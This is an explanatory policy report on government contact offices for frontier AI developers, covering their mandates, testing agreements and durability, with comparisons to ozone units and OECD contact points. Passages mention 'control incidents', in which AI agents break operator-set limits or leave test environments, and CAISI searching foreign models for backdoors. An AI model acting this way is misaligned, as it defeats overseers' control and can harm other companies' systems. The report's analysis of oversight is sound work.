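# National contact points for frontier AI developers: mandates, powers and durability

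## What a national contact point for AI developers is

A national contact point for AI developers is the office a government names as the first point of contact for companies building the most capable AI systems. The British and American offices date from 2023, and most others from 2024 or 2025. They are usually small technical bodies inside a ministry or a research agency. Governments want them because a developer learns what a new model can do before anyone else, and officials who hear late have little time to prepare banks, hospitals or power companies. Most of these offices can only talk with companies and test models by agreement, while the European Commission, through its AI Office, can also demand documents and impose fines.

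In August 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to decide whom to tell about the possible dangers of Astra, an unreleased model it was testing. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber skill in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and undertook to test the model with "relevant government agencies", which it did not name. A White House official told the news site Axios that the company had voluntarily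 informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

A company in that position could contact several offices in Washington. The obvious choice was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's standards agency. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the U.S. Department of Commerce had made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research. NIST (2025) announced the change in June 2025. OpenAI also knew CAISI's staff, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

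But Astra's problem was a cyber problem, and President Trump had assigned that subject to other agencies two months earlier. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, decides which models have cyber skills advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency, to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model is covered and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Software flaws that a model has already found go to a separate clearinghouse, which the Treasury was to form with the NSA and CISA to coordinate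 patching. NIST is only consulted on the framework's design, and the order does not mention CAISI.

Officials finished the framework days before OpenAI's announcement. They went over it with invited companies on 4 August and did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). OpenAI was better placed than most because it, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Even so, Axios reported that companies did not know how to engage the government or who would review the models. A smaller developer with the same test results and no invitation would have had no published procedure to follow. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, again without naming a government office.

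The choice of contact points has since grown. On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others, as the Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's new term for AI.) CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's primary point of contact.

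### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The group changes as models improve, so any fixed list goes out of date. Governments that want to attach consequences to the label need a threshold, and the US threshold is classified. The Congressional Research Service told Congress in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the executive order does not define "covered frontier model". A company can therefore be a frontier developer in the ordinary sense and still not know whether its next model is covered until it asks.

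A contact point is the office a government names as the first place for a company, another state or an international body to turn to on a subject. The naming only establishes whom to contact. Whether the office has experts, money or power depends on its mandate, the text that sets out its tasks and authority.

A national focal point is a contact point that each member state is asked to name under an international agreement or programme. Under the World Health Organization's health regulations, for instance, every member state keeps an office that can send and receive urgent notices about disease outbreaks. By contrast, governments created the AI offices described here on their own initiative, without a treaty.

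A national authority is a focal point that also has domestic legal powers. Each state that belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention has one, which collects declarations from chemical companies so that the state can report to the international body. For AI, people often propose that an existing contact point take on a national authority's work, which requires new law and usually a different kind of staff.

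### Four roles

Liaison requires the fewest resources of any role. The office takes a developer's call and finds the officials who need the information. It needs a telephone number, a named person to answer it, and enough standing in government that other agencies listen.

A government agency can be briefed on a model without being able to examine it. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept its model Mythos Preview from public release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government before anyone outside the company received the model, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). CISA, which helps protect the banks and power plants that such a model might be used to attack, was also briefed. But two sources told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that CISA had no access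 to the model, although more than 40 companies and organisations did, the NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA received access only around June, and even then the White House cyber office had set no clear parameters for its use, an official told Defense One (2026).

Technical testing needs experts, computing power and access to the model, preferably before release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A tester whose requests are refused learns how well the model refuses, but little about what it could do for someone who got past the safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center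 for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold (2026), for *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that CAISI has far fewer staff and far less computing power than the companies whose models it examines.

Developers grant access under such agreements voluntarily, and other agencies can ask for it too. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency was talking with developers to gain "access to all the models", as ExecutiveGov reported in *Tim Kosiba*. He did not say whether any company had yet given the agency an unreleased model. By then, the White House had told developers that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter. Testing these models before release would be especially useful, because developers cannot enforce later safeguards on users who have downloaded the weights.

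Receiving incident reports resembles liaison in that the office waits for companies to contact it, but companies have more reason to keep quiet. An incident report is a notice that a model or its security has failed in a defined way, and sending one may drive customers away or go against lawyers' advice. The role therefore needs a legal duty on companies to report, with a definition of what they must report and a deadline. Without that duty, the office hears only from companies that choose to report and cannot tell whether the rest had no incidents or did not disclose them.

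The United States has so far only asked AI developers to share information about incidents. On 16 October 2026 CAISSI, CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and evaluate advanced AI agents. They include sharing information on "control incidents" and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA center, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A control incident is one in which an AI agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator set. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in the National Law Review, notes that it can also be an ordinary cyber incident, because an agent that leaves its test environment may compromise another company's systems. A single incident could therefore call for a legally required report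 to CISA and voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA center. Clayton's task force is to review how the government receives reports of breaches and hacks, according to the charter described in Cybernews's *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

Enforcement requires legal powers to demand information, stop releases and impose fines. CAISSI's published tasks include none of these, and under the executive order, the section on frontier models cannot be read as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance. Yet the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model that same summer, as the Congressional Research Service noted. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wrote that the shutdown lasted nineteen days and was imposed through an export control order. The government therefore could compel a developer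 to act, but it did so under law written for other purposes and outside the office that served as companies' contact point.

One office can hold all four roles. The developer then has only one office to contact, and the people who can order a delay have seen the test results themselves. But companies are likely to be less candid with an office that can punish them, and will think harder about handing over a model without safeguards or admitting a near-miss. The Congressional Research Service says that even the voluntary American framework may expose companies to more probing questions about model architecture and training data.

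A separate objection, raised by the Federation of American Scientists in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside party able to catch errors. The Federation proposed that federally funded research centres assess the models and that the agencies keep the final decision. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they all work for the same administration, so the objection stands. An outside assessment would take time, and the whole window is only 30 days.

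### The offices today

The table lists the bodies that now hold at least one of these roles. The roles shown for the European Union come from the AI Act, and those for other bodies outside the United States come from governments' descriptions at launch. What these bodies do in practice may have changed since.

| Place | Office | Host ministry | Founded | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISSI | Department of Commerce, within NIST | 2023 | Liaison, testing, voluntary incident reports |
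| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2023 | Liaison, testing |
| European Union | AI Office | European Commission | 2024 | Liaison, testing, incident reports, enforcement |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, through its IT promotion agency | 2024 | Liaison, guidance on testing |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Science and ICT, through a research institute | 2024 | Liaison, testing |
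| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Digital Development and Information, at a university centre | 2024 | Research on testing |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 | Research on testing |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | 2025 | Research on testing |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced 2025 | Liaison, testing |
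| France | INESIA | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | 2025 | Research on testing |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | None; a network of existing institutes | 2025 | Liaison with foreign bodies |

Only the AI Office has all four roles. For most of the others, "testing" can mean anything from examining an unreleased model to writing guidance on how someone else might do so. The British and American institutes, which have carried out a pre-deployment test together, are at the demanding end of that range. The table leaves out agencies that do part of the work without the title, such as the NSA and CISA in the United States.

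### Four tests of durability

None of these bodies is much more than three years old, which is too short a record to show whether such an office lasts. "Lasting" can also mean several things, and a body may manage one and fail another. Four tests keep them apart:

1. Existence: the office is still there, under whatever name.
2. Tasks: it still has the work that its mandate gave it, and no other body has taken that work over.
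3. Means: it keeps its staff, its money and its access to models.
4. Influence: its findings still affect what governments or companies decide.

Whether a national contact point exists is the easiest fact to check and the least informative. The US center has changed its name twice, and on 24 November 2026 it was still asking for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

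Checking whether an office has kept its tasks means comparing its old and new mandates, as well as the mandates of the agencies around it. An office can lose work while its own mandate stays the same, if a later order gives another agency the decision that its work used to inform. The list of tasks that Commerce published in 2025 and the one on NIST's current page match almost line for line, with "SI" in place of "AI", which suggests that the center has kept all of its tasks. But the executive order of June 2026 may have reduced its role in cyber testing in this way.

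A contact point's means can be measured by its headcount, budget and signed agreements. CISA shows that an established agency can still be short of them. Axios reported that by April 2026 CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, the president had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million, and it lacked access to the AI model that most worried the industries it protects. Access is worth checking separately from funding, because under a voluntary agreement a developer can withdraw it even if the office's budget stays the same.

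Influence is the hardest to establish. It requires showing that a decision would have gone differently without the office, such as a delayed release, a repaired safeguard or a model that officials chose to restrict. NIST says its agreements encourage voluntary product improvements, but outsiders rarely see the test reports or the changes that followed. Formal rules are a partial substitute for this evidence. Under the June order, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before designating a covered model, but not the Secretary of Commerce. The center's results may still reach the NSA's director, but the order does not require him to ask for them.

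An office suffers a loss of function when it still exists but its tasks, access or influence have passed to others. Outsiders can easily miss this because the website stays up and the staff keep publishing. A developer may find out only when it reports something urgent and learns that another agency makes the decision.

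## How the mandates are written

Whether another agency can take over an office's decisions depends partly on the wording of the office's mandate. Eight kinds of clause matter most to the companies and agencies that deal with it:

- legal basis: who issued the text, and so who can change or withdraw it
- tasks: what the office must do
- risks covered: which dangers it may examine
- exclusivity: whether companies must go to this office or may choose another
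- powers over companies: whether it can demand documents, access to a model or changes to a product
- trade secrets: what stops officials from passing on what a company has shown them
- consultation: whether other agencies must ask the office before they act
- publication: whether the office must publish its findings, and who can stop it

Omissions from a mandate also matter. For example, if a mandate has no clause on publication, the office's superiors decide what the public sees, and they can decide differently next time.

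### The US center, clause by clause

The US center's present mandate began as a press statement on 3 June 2025, in which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to reform the AI Safety Institute. The department described the new center's purpose in one sentence and listed six tasks. A week later, NIST's acting director showed the same sentence to the agency's advisory committee in Burkhardt's *NIST Announcements* (2025), but added nothing about legal authority or funding.

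The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Commerce Secretary set up its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, by statement, and it rests on his authority over his own department. Members of Congress have proposed bills to give the center a statutory basis. Unless one becomes law, a secretary can alter or close the center by issuing another statement.

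A president can also have a mandate reworded. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" in their websites, reports and policy documents. This probably explains the center's third name. The order applies only to "non-statutory documents", according to the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, and does not require agencies to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Officials could reword the center's mandate at once because it was a web page, which they could not have done if it were an act of Congress.

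Two of the center's six tasks directly concern American developers. It works with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security. Two more tasks concern foreign competition. The center compares American systems with those of adversaries, tracks the adoption of foreign systems, and searches adversaries' systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is part of this work.

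The center has two other tasks. It is to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. It is also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Because the same office tests American models and has instructions to argue against foreign rules, a foreign regulator has some reason to discount a reassuring result from it, even if the center's scientists are entirely honest.

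Apart from the new terms, the main difference between the current NIST page and the 2025 statement is that the page refers to "NIST staff" rather than the agency's Information Technology Laboratory.

A few words in the text determine how far the center's mandate reaches. The center leads "unclassified" evaluations, which leaves the lead on classified ones to others, and the executive order of June 2026 gave the design of a classified cyber benchmark to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The risks must be "demonstrable", which steers the center away from dangers nobody has yet shown in a test. But the text introduces cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons with "such as", so the list is open. The center could therefore help write the October 2026 practices on AI agents that break their limits, a danger not among the three examples, without a new mandate.

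The phrase "primary point of contact" does not make the role exclusive, and the sentence it appears in covers only testing and collaborative research. When NIST repeated the phrase in May 2026, it added the development of best practices. Neither version covers a stolen model or an emergency. A developer can call the NSA first without breaking any rule, and an NSA official who takes the call has no duty to pass it on.

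The mandate's largest omission is that it places no duty on companies. None of the six tasks requires a developer to sign an agreement, hand over a model, answer a question or act on a finding. The center can offer expertise, a secure place to test and some goodwill in Washington, and each company decides whether that is enough reason to cooperate.

The center must coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, but the mandate does not require them to coordinate with the center. The Secretary of Commerce could not require it either, because he has no authority over them. The president does, and his June order made NIST's director one of the officials to be consulted on the voluntary framework for covered models. That consultation is hard to enforce because the order, by its terms, creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If the lead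 agencies skipped the consultation, a developer could complain only to the White House.

Lutnick has more authority over developers than the center has. In late June 2026 he cleared Anthropic's Mythos model for companies and agencies after a government block, saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). He may well have asked the center for advice, but its mandate did not require him to. The 2025 statement's only link to such decisions is an instruction that the center collaborate with other Commerce bureaus, including the one that administers export controls.

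The mandate has no clause on trade secrets. General law covers part of the gap. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential business information without authority, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold it from the public. Neither law was written with model weights in mind. On published terms alone, the June order gives companies more protection, because it makes government access to a covered model under its framework subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

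The missing publication clause has already had consequences. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Some publishing continued. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the center's notice of its assessment of that model came after the reported instruction, and NIST published a draft guide on evaluation methods in late November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the change in reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research by November. These exceptions do not include results on American models, for which the staff had no clause to cite against an order not to publish.

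The text is equally vague about who may direct the staff. The 2025 statement places the center within NIST, but nothing in the mandate prevents officials there from also reporting to other offices. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), they were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

### The voluntary testing agreements

The center cannot require developers to provide models, so it depends on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two, both memorandums of understanding, in August 2024 with what was then the AI Safety Institute. The memorandums set up access for the institute to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and each company would also study how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks.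 The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

The arrangement led to at least some repairs. In September 2025 the center reported that it had worked with both companies to find security issues in their systems, and that both had published accounts of specific improvements resulting from its research and evaluations (NIST, 2025). The British institute took part in that work. The center and both companies had an interest in describing the work as a success, but a company gains little by inventing a flaw in its own product, so the basic account is credible.

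In May 2026 the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the Secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

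The new terms go further than the 2024 announcement in a few respects. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies convened by the center. The taskforce partly makes up for the lack of a duty to consult, because an NSA or Energy Department specialist who has joined a test already knows the result, but the center can only invite such specialists. The stated purposes have also shifted from research on safety risks and their mitigation towards national security and "the state of international AI competition", and the new announcement does not mention the British institute.

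Neither announcement included the text of the agreements, so outsiders know only the outline. On several points that would matter in a dispute, the outline is blank:

- how many days before release the center receives a model
- whether the company must wait for the results before it releases
- whether it must repair a serious flaw, or explain why it has not
- whether the center may publish what it finds
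- whether the company must report later incidents with the same model

The signed memoranda may deal with some of these, but a developer that has not signed, or a foreign government deciding how much weight to give an American test, cannot tell whether they do. The June order at least sets a figure of up to 30 days for access to covered models.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the 2024 memoranda as not legally binding, and nothing in the 2026 announcement suggests that the new ones are different. Either side could presumably stop cooperating, and no court would order a company to deliver its next model. NIST has announced no notice period. But a developer that withdrew would attract attention at a bad time, and it would still need the government as a customer and as the authority on exports. The government would lose early access to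 the model. These pressures probably do more than the wording to keep the agreements in place, though they would weaken if a company came to think that testing brought it more trouble than credit.

The Commerce Department removed the May 2026 announcement of the agreements from its website within a week, and the link later redirected to the center's own site, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Officials did not immediately explain the removal. There is no sign that the agreements themselves lapsed.

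Companies are likely to be more candid under voluntary agreements because the office cannot punish them. The terms are also quick to change. For example, the center added classified testing without going to Congress. But voluntary agreements work best with companies that already want to be tested. A developer that is in a hurry or expects a bad result can decline, and the center then has no way to learn what the tests would have revealed.

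### The British, European and Korean texts

UK AISI has much the same legal footing as the US center. Ministers created it in November 2023, without an act of Parliament, as part of what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Their policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the tasks of evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out safety research and sharing information. The paper also stated that the institute was not a regulator, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily.

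The British text originally covered a wider range of risks than the American one, including harm to society and loss of human control over advanced systems as well as misuse. In February 2025 the technology secretary gave the institute its present name and shifted its focus to security and crime, which did not require a vote in Parliament.

A Commission decision of 24 January 2024 set up the AI Office inside the Commission's digital department and listed its tasks, which include developing ways to evaluate general-purpose models. The powers come from the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted later that year. The act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models, so a developer does not face 27 national regulators over those rules. The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers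 apply from 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to supply documents and information, but must state the request's legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. If the answers don't show whether the developer complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Article 93 then lets the Commission require the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

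Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing access for an evaluation. The last two grounds matter most for a testing office, because they make refusal expensive even when nobody has yet proved that the model is dangerous. The act does not require a developer to obtain approval before release.

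The European text also covers points that the American one does not. Article 78 obliges officials and the experts they use to protect trade secrets and source code. Member states must help the AI Office with its tasks. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as carrying systemic risk, while protecting confidential business information. It has no general duty to publish test results.

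South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a state research institute, about a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the institute only a weak statutory basis. As passed, it allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute but does not require it. The tasks are those of a research body: analysing risks, studying evaluation methods and safety standards, and cooperating with institutes abroad.

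The act also places safety duties on companies whose models exceed a computing threshold, and lets the minister investigate and issue corrective orders. The maximum fine for defying an order is 30 million won, which is too small to trouble a frontier developer. The institute can advise the minister, but refusing to deal with the institute does not in itself break the act.

The table compares the four mandates. "None" means the founding texts contain no such clause, even if general law or later practice fills the gap.

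| Clause | US center | UK AISI | AI Office | South Korea's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce statement, 2025 | Ministerial policy paper, 2023 | Commission decision, 2024, and AI Act | AI Basic Act; the minister "may" operate it |
| Tasks | Standards, agreements, testing, foreign models, representation abroad | Testing, research, information sharing | Supervision, evaluation methods, enforcement | Risk analysis, research on testing and standards, cooperation abroad |
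| Risks covered | "Demonstrable" risks to national security | Broad in 2023; security and crime since 2025 | Systemic risks and other duties of model providers | Risks to life, body and property |
| Exclusivity | "Primary" contact for testing and research | None | Exclusive for the rules on general-purpose models | None |
| Powers over companies | None | None | Information, evaluation, corrective measures, fines | None; the minister holds them |
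| Trade secrets | None | Existing law | Express duty of confidentiality | None specific to the institute |
| Duties of other bodies | None | None | Member states must assist | None specific to the institute |
| Publication | None | No fixed duty | List of models with systemic risk | None specific to the institute |

### Whether statute matters more than breadth

Judging by the table, a statutory basis seems to matter more than a broad list of tasks. The US center has many tasks but no power to compel anyone, while the AI Office can fine a company for refusing it access to a model. The June 2026 order is further evidence of this. President Trump was able to give the decisions on covered models to the NSA without amending any law, because no law had given them to the center. The order leaves intact any authority that Congress has granted to an agency, so a statutory task would have been harder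 to move.

South Korea's institute has a statutory basis but, on paper, less influence over companies than the US center has gained through its agreements. Under the Korean act, the minister "may operate" the institute, and so is also free to stop operating it. The act protects the minister's power to run such an institute, which has some value when budgets are tight but gives developers no reason to deal with it.

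Even the EU's AI Act protects the AI Office less than it seems to, because it defines references to the office as references to the Commission, so the legal powers belong to the Commission as a whole. A future Commission could rename the office or merge it into another department by changing the Commission's own 2024 decision, but it would still have to supervise the models. Developers would lose a familiar contact point and keep all their obligations. In Washington, the contact point has so far survived, but another agency has taken over some of the decisions.

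A broad mandate is useful mostly because it lets an office respond to risks that nobody foresaw. An office that can examine risks "such as" the three named in its mandate can start work on a new one the week it appears. A legislature that lists risks or thresholds too precisely may have to amend them later, and AI models change faster than most parliaments can pass amendments. However, a broad mandate does not by itself give an office access to models for testing.

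The claim is right about powers over companies and only partly right about the rest. If Congress copied the 2025 statement into law, the center's six tasks would be harder for the next secretary to change, but developers could still refuse to cooperate and the NSA would still decide which models are covered. An act that required developers to give the center access before release would change more than one that confirmed its present tasks, even if it were shorter.

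Several of the missing clauses could be added without legislation. A president can order agencies to consult the center, as the June order did for other officials, and a Commerce Secretary can promise to publish the center's findings on a fixed schedule. Either measure would stand unless a successor reversed it. But in a country governed by law, a general duty on developers to hand over a model normally has to come from a legislature.

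## How national focal points have fared in international programmes

National focal points have a much longer record than the AI offices, and some of the programmes that rely on them publish figures on what they do. These figures show that results can differ widely under a single set of rules. All 52 governments in the OECD's business conduct programme accepted the same rules for their contact points, but staffing ranges from the equivalent of seven full-time posts to a tenth of one.

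### Why treaty bodies want one office per state

Police forces adopted national contact points early. Representatives of 20 countries met in Vienna in 1923 and set up the organisation now known as INTERPOL, with direct contact between police forces among its aims. In 1927, members meeting in Amsterdam decided that every member must establish a central point of contact within its police, according to INTERPOL's *Our history*. These offices were the forerunners of today's National Central Bureaus, which INTERPOL describes as the contact point for all its activities in the field.

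Treaty secretariats want national focal points because a secretariat may have a few dozen staff to deal with nearly 200 member governments, and it cannot keep track of which ministry handles what in each of them. A named office gives it an address for urgent notices and someone to chase when a yearly report is late, and makes it less likely that two ministries will send contradictory answers. The agreements on nuclear accidents and nuclear material also rely on such offices, as do the health and chemical weapons agreements.

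Naming an office takes a government almost no effort, which also makes the office easy to neglect. Contact lists go out of date when officials change jobs and nobody tells the secretariat. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warned of this in a study of how to build a directory of cyber contacts. It advised the directory's managers to ask governments for updates regularly, and noted that only a few secretariats send test messages to see how quickly a contact responds.

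### National ozone units

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its members to phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A 2016 amendment added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate. Every member must license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals and report each year how much of each it produced, imported and exported. Someone in each government has to do this work, though the treaty does not require countries to have an ozone unit.

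The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which industrialised countries pay into, covers much of the cost of focal points in developing countries. When a government applies for an "institutional strengthening" grant, it names the unit that will spend the money, usually in the environment ministry, and so designates its focal point. The grants range from tens of thousands of dollars a year for a small country to several hundred thousand for the largest, and cover expenses such as salaries, office costs and public information. Each grant lasts two or three years. To renew it, the government reports on what the unit did and submits a plan for the next phase.

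The unit plans its year around the treaty's deadlines. It either issues licences to refrigerant importers or advises the ministry that does. Companies cannot legally import refrigerants without a licence, so they have a clear reason to deal with the unit. It compares the licences with customs records and sends the national totals to the protocol's secretariat by the end of September. During the rest of the year, it arranges training for customs officers, who have to recognise mislabelled gas cylinders, and for technicians switching to new refrigerants. A committee of ten member states examines late reports and figures above a country's limit, and asks the government concerned to explain them.

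The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the Fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries by June 2026, of which 86 per cent are complete. They range from setting up the ozone units to training programmes. The units have become a standing item in the Fund's budget. When TEAP (2026), the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, estimated how much money the Fund would need next, it listed institutional strengthening and other standard activities under their own heading, alongside the phase-out of older refrigerants and the phase-down of HFCs. An ozone officer can therefore expect the unit's funding to come up for decision on a known date, before people who have funded it many times.

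The units' weak points are staffing and the low rank of their officers. After an evaluation in 2000, the Fund's Executive Committee urged governments to give each unit a clear mandate and access to decision-makers, and to ensure that its officers were senior enough and stayed long enough to do the work. Many units probably lacked these things, or the committee would not have asked for them. A unit of one or two people loses most of its knowledge when one of them leaves. A junior official in an environment ministry may also have trouble persuading the customs service to share its records.

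Grants also create dependence. UNEP's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012) recommended that the members consider whether institutional strengthening money would be available in future, especially for countries that use small amounts of the chemicals. By its own count, the Multilateral Fund has given those countries about $350 million for all purposes, compared with $3.7 billion for the larger users. They have few factories to convert, so there will be little reason to give them grants once the last chemicals are gone, though someone will still have to watch for smuggling and file the reports.

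Four former Soviet states, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, received support for their ozone offices through the Global Environment Facility (GEF) rather than the Fund. As its title indicates, the project "Continued Institutional Strengthening Support" was a second round of help. Its planned budget was $1.24 million, according to the facility's evaluation office (GEF IEO 2011). The four governments had taken on the treaty's duties, but they were still to contribute only $108,040, or about 9 per cent.

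The ozone treaty is widely regarded as the most successful environmental agreement, but factors other than the national ozone units may explain its success. Chemical companies found substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Industrialised countries also met their targets without grants. The case for the units rests on small countries with no chemical industry and few environmental officials, where it is hard to see who else would have run the licensing and reported the figures.

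### OECD National Contact Points

Among the older programmes, the network of National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct most closely resembles the AI offices, because its offices deal with companies but cannot compel them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises in 1976. They are recommendations from governments to companies on matters such as human rights, employment, bribery and the environment. Governments added the contact points in 1984 to promote the Guidelines, and in 2000 gave them the job of handling complaints, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026).

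A government that adheres to the Guidelines must set up a contact point, but may choose its structure. Twenty of the 52 offices consist of officials from a single ministry, and 11 bring together several ministries or agencies. Another 14 combine officials with representatives of outside groups such as business and trade unions. Four consist of outside experts whom the government appoints, and three are hybrids. The OECD sets criteria for how every office must work. It must be visible, accessible, transparent, accountable, impartial, equitable and predictable, and its work must be compatible with the Guidelines. The aim is "functional equivalence", meaning that a complainant should get an equally effective hearing in Lisbon or Seoul even though the two offices are structured differently.

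In a typical year a contact point holds a few events to explain the Guidelines, comments on its government's policies towards business and handles any complaints it receives. It also reports on this work to the OECD, using a form such as the *National Contact Point reporting questionnaire 2025*. These yearly reports are one reason why much more is known about contact points than about most other national focal points.

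Anyone can bring a complaint about a company that operates in or from the country concerned. If several countries are involved, their contact points first agree on which will lead. The lead office then decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. If it does, the office offers to bring the two sides together, usually with a mediator. It ends the case with a public statement, which may contain recommendations and, in some countries, a finding on whether the company followed the Guidelines. It is supposed to check later what the company has done since.

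A complaint against Uber shows what this procedure can do and how slow it is. In April 2021 an international alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch office about drivers' pay and safety and about the way Uber blocked and deactivated accounts. Mediation never began because the two sides could not agree on its terms. In May 2025, four years after the complaint, the office found that Uber had failed to observe the Guidelines in three ways, one of which concerned deactivations and the risks of leaving such decisions to algorithms. The office recommended changes and promised to follow up after a year, but Uber faced no fine.

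The offices received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous annual record of 58, and 32 offices received at least one. Individuals brought 71 per cent of the new cases, up from 23 per cent a year earlier, while the numbers from other groups changed little. Individuals' cases are the least likely to pass the first stage. Among cases closed that year, the offices accepted 39 per cent of those from individuals and 86 per cent of those from non-governmental organisations, so they will turn away some of the 120 complaints.

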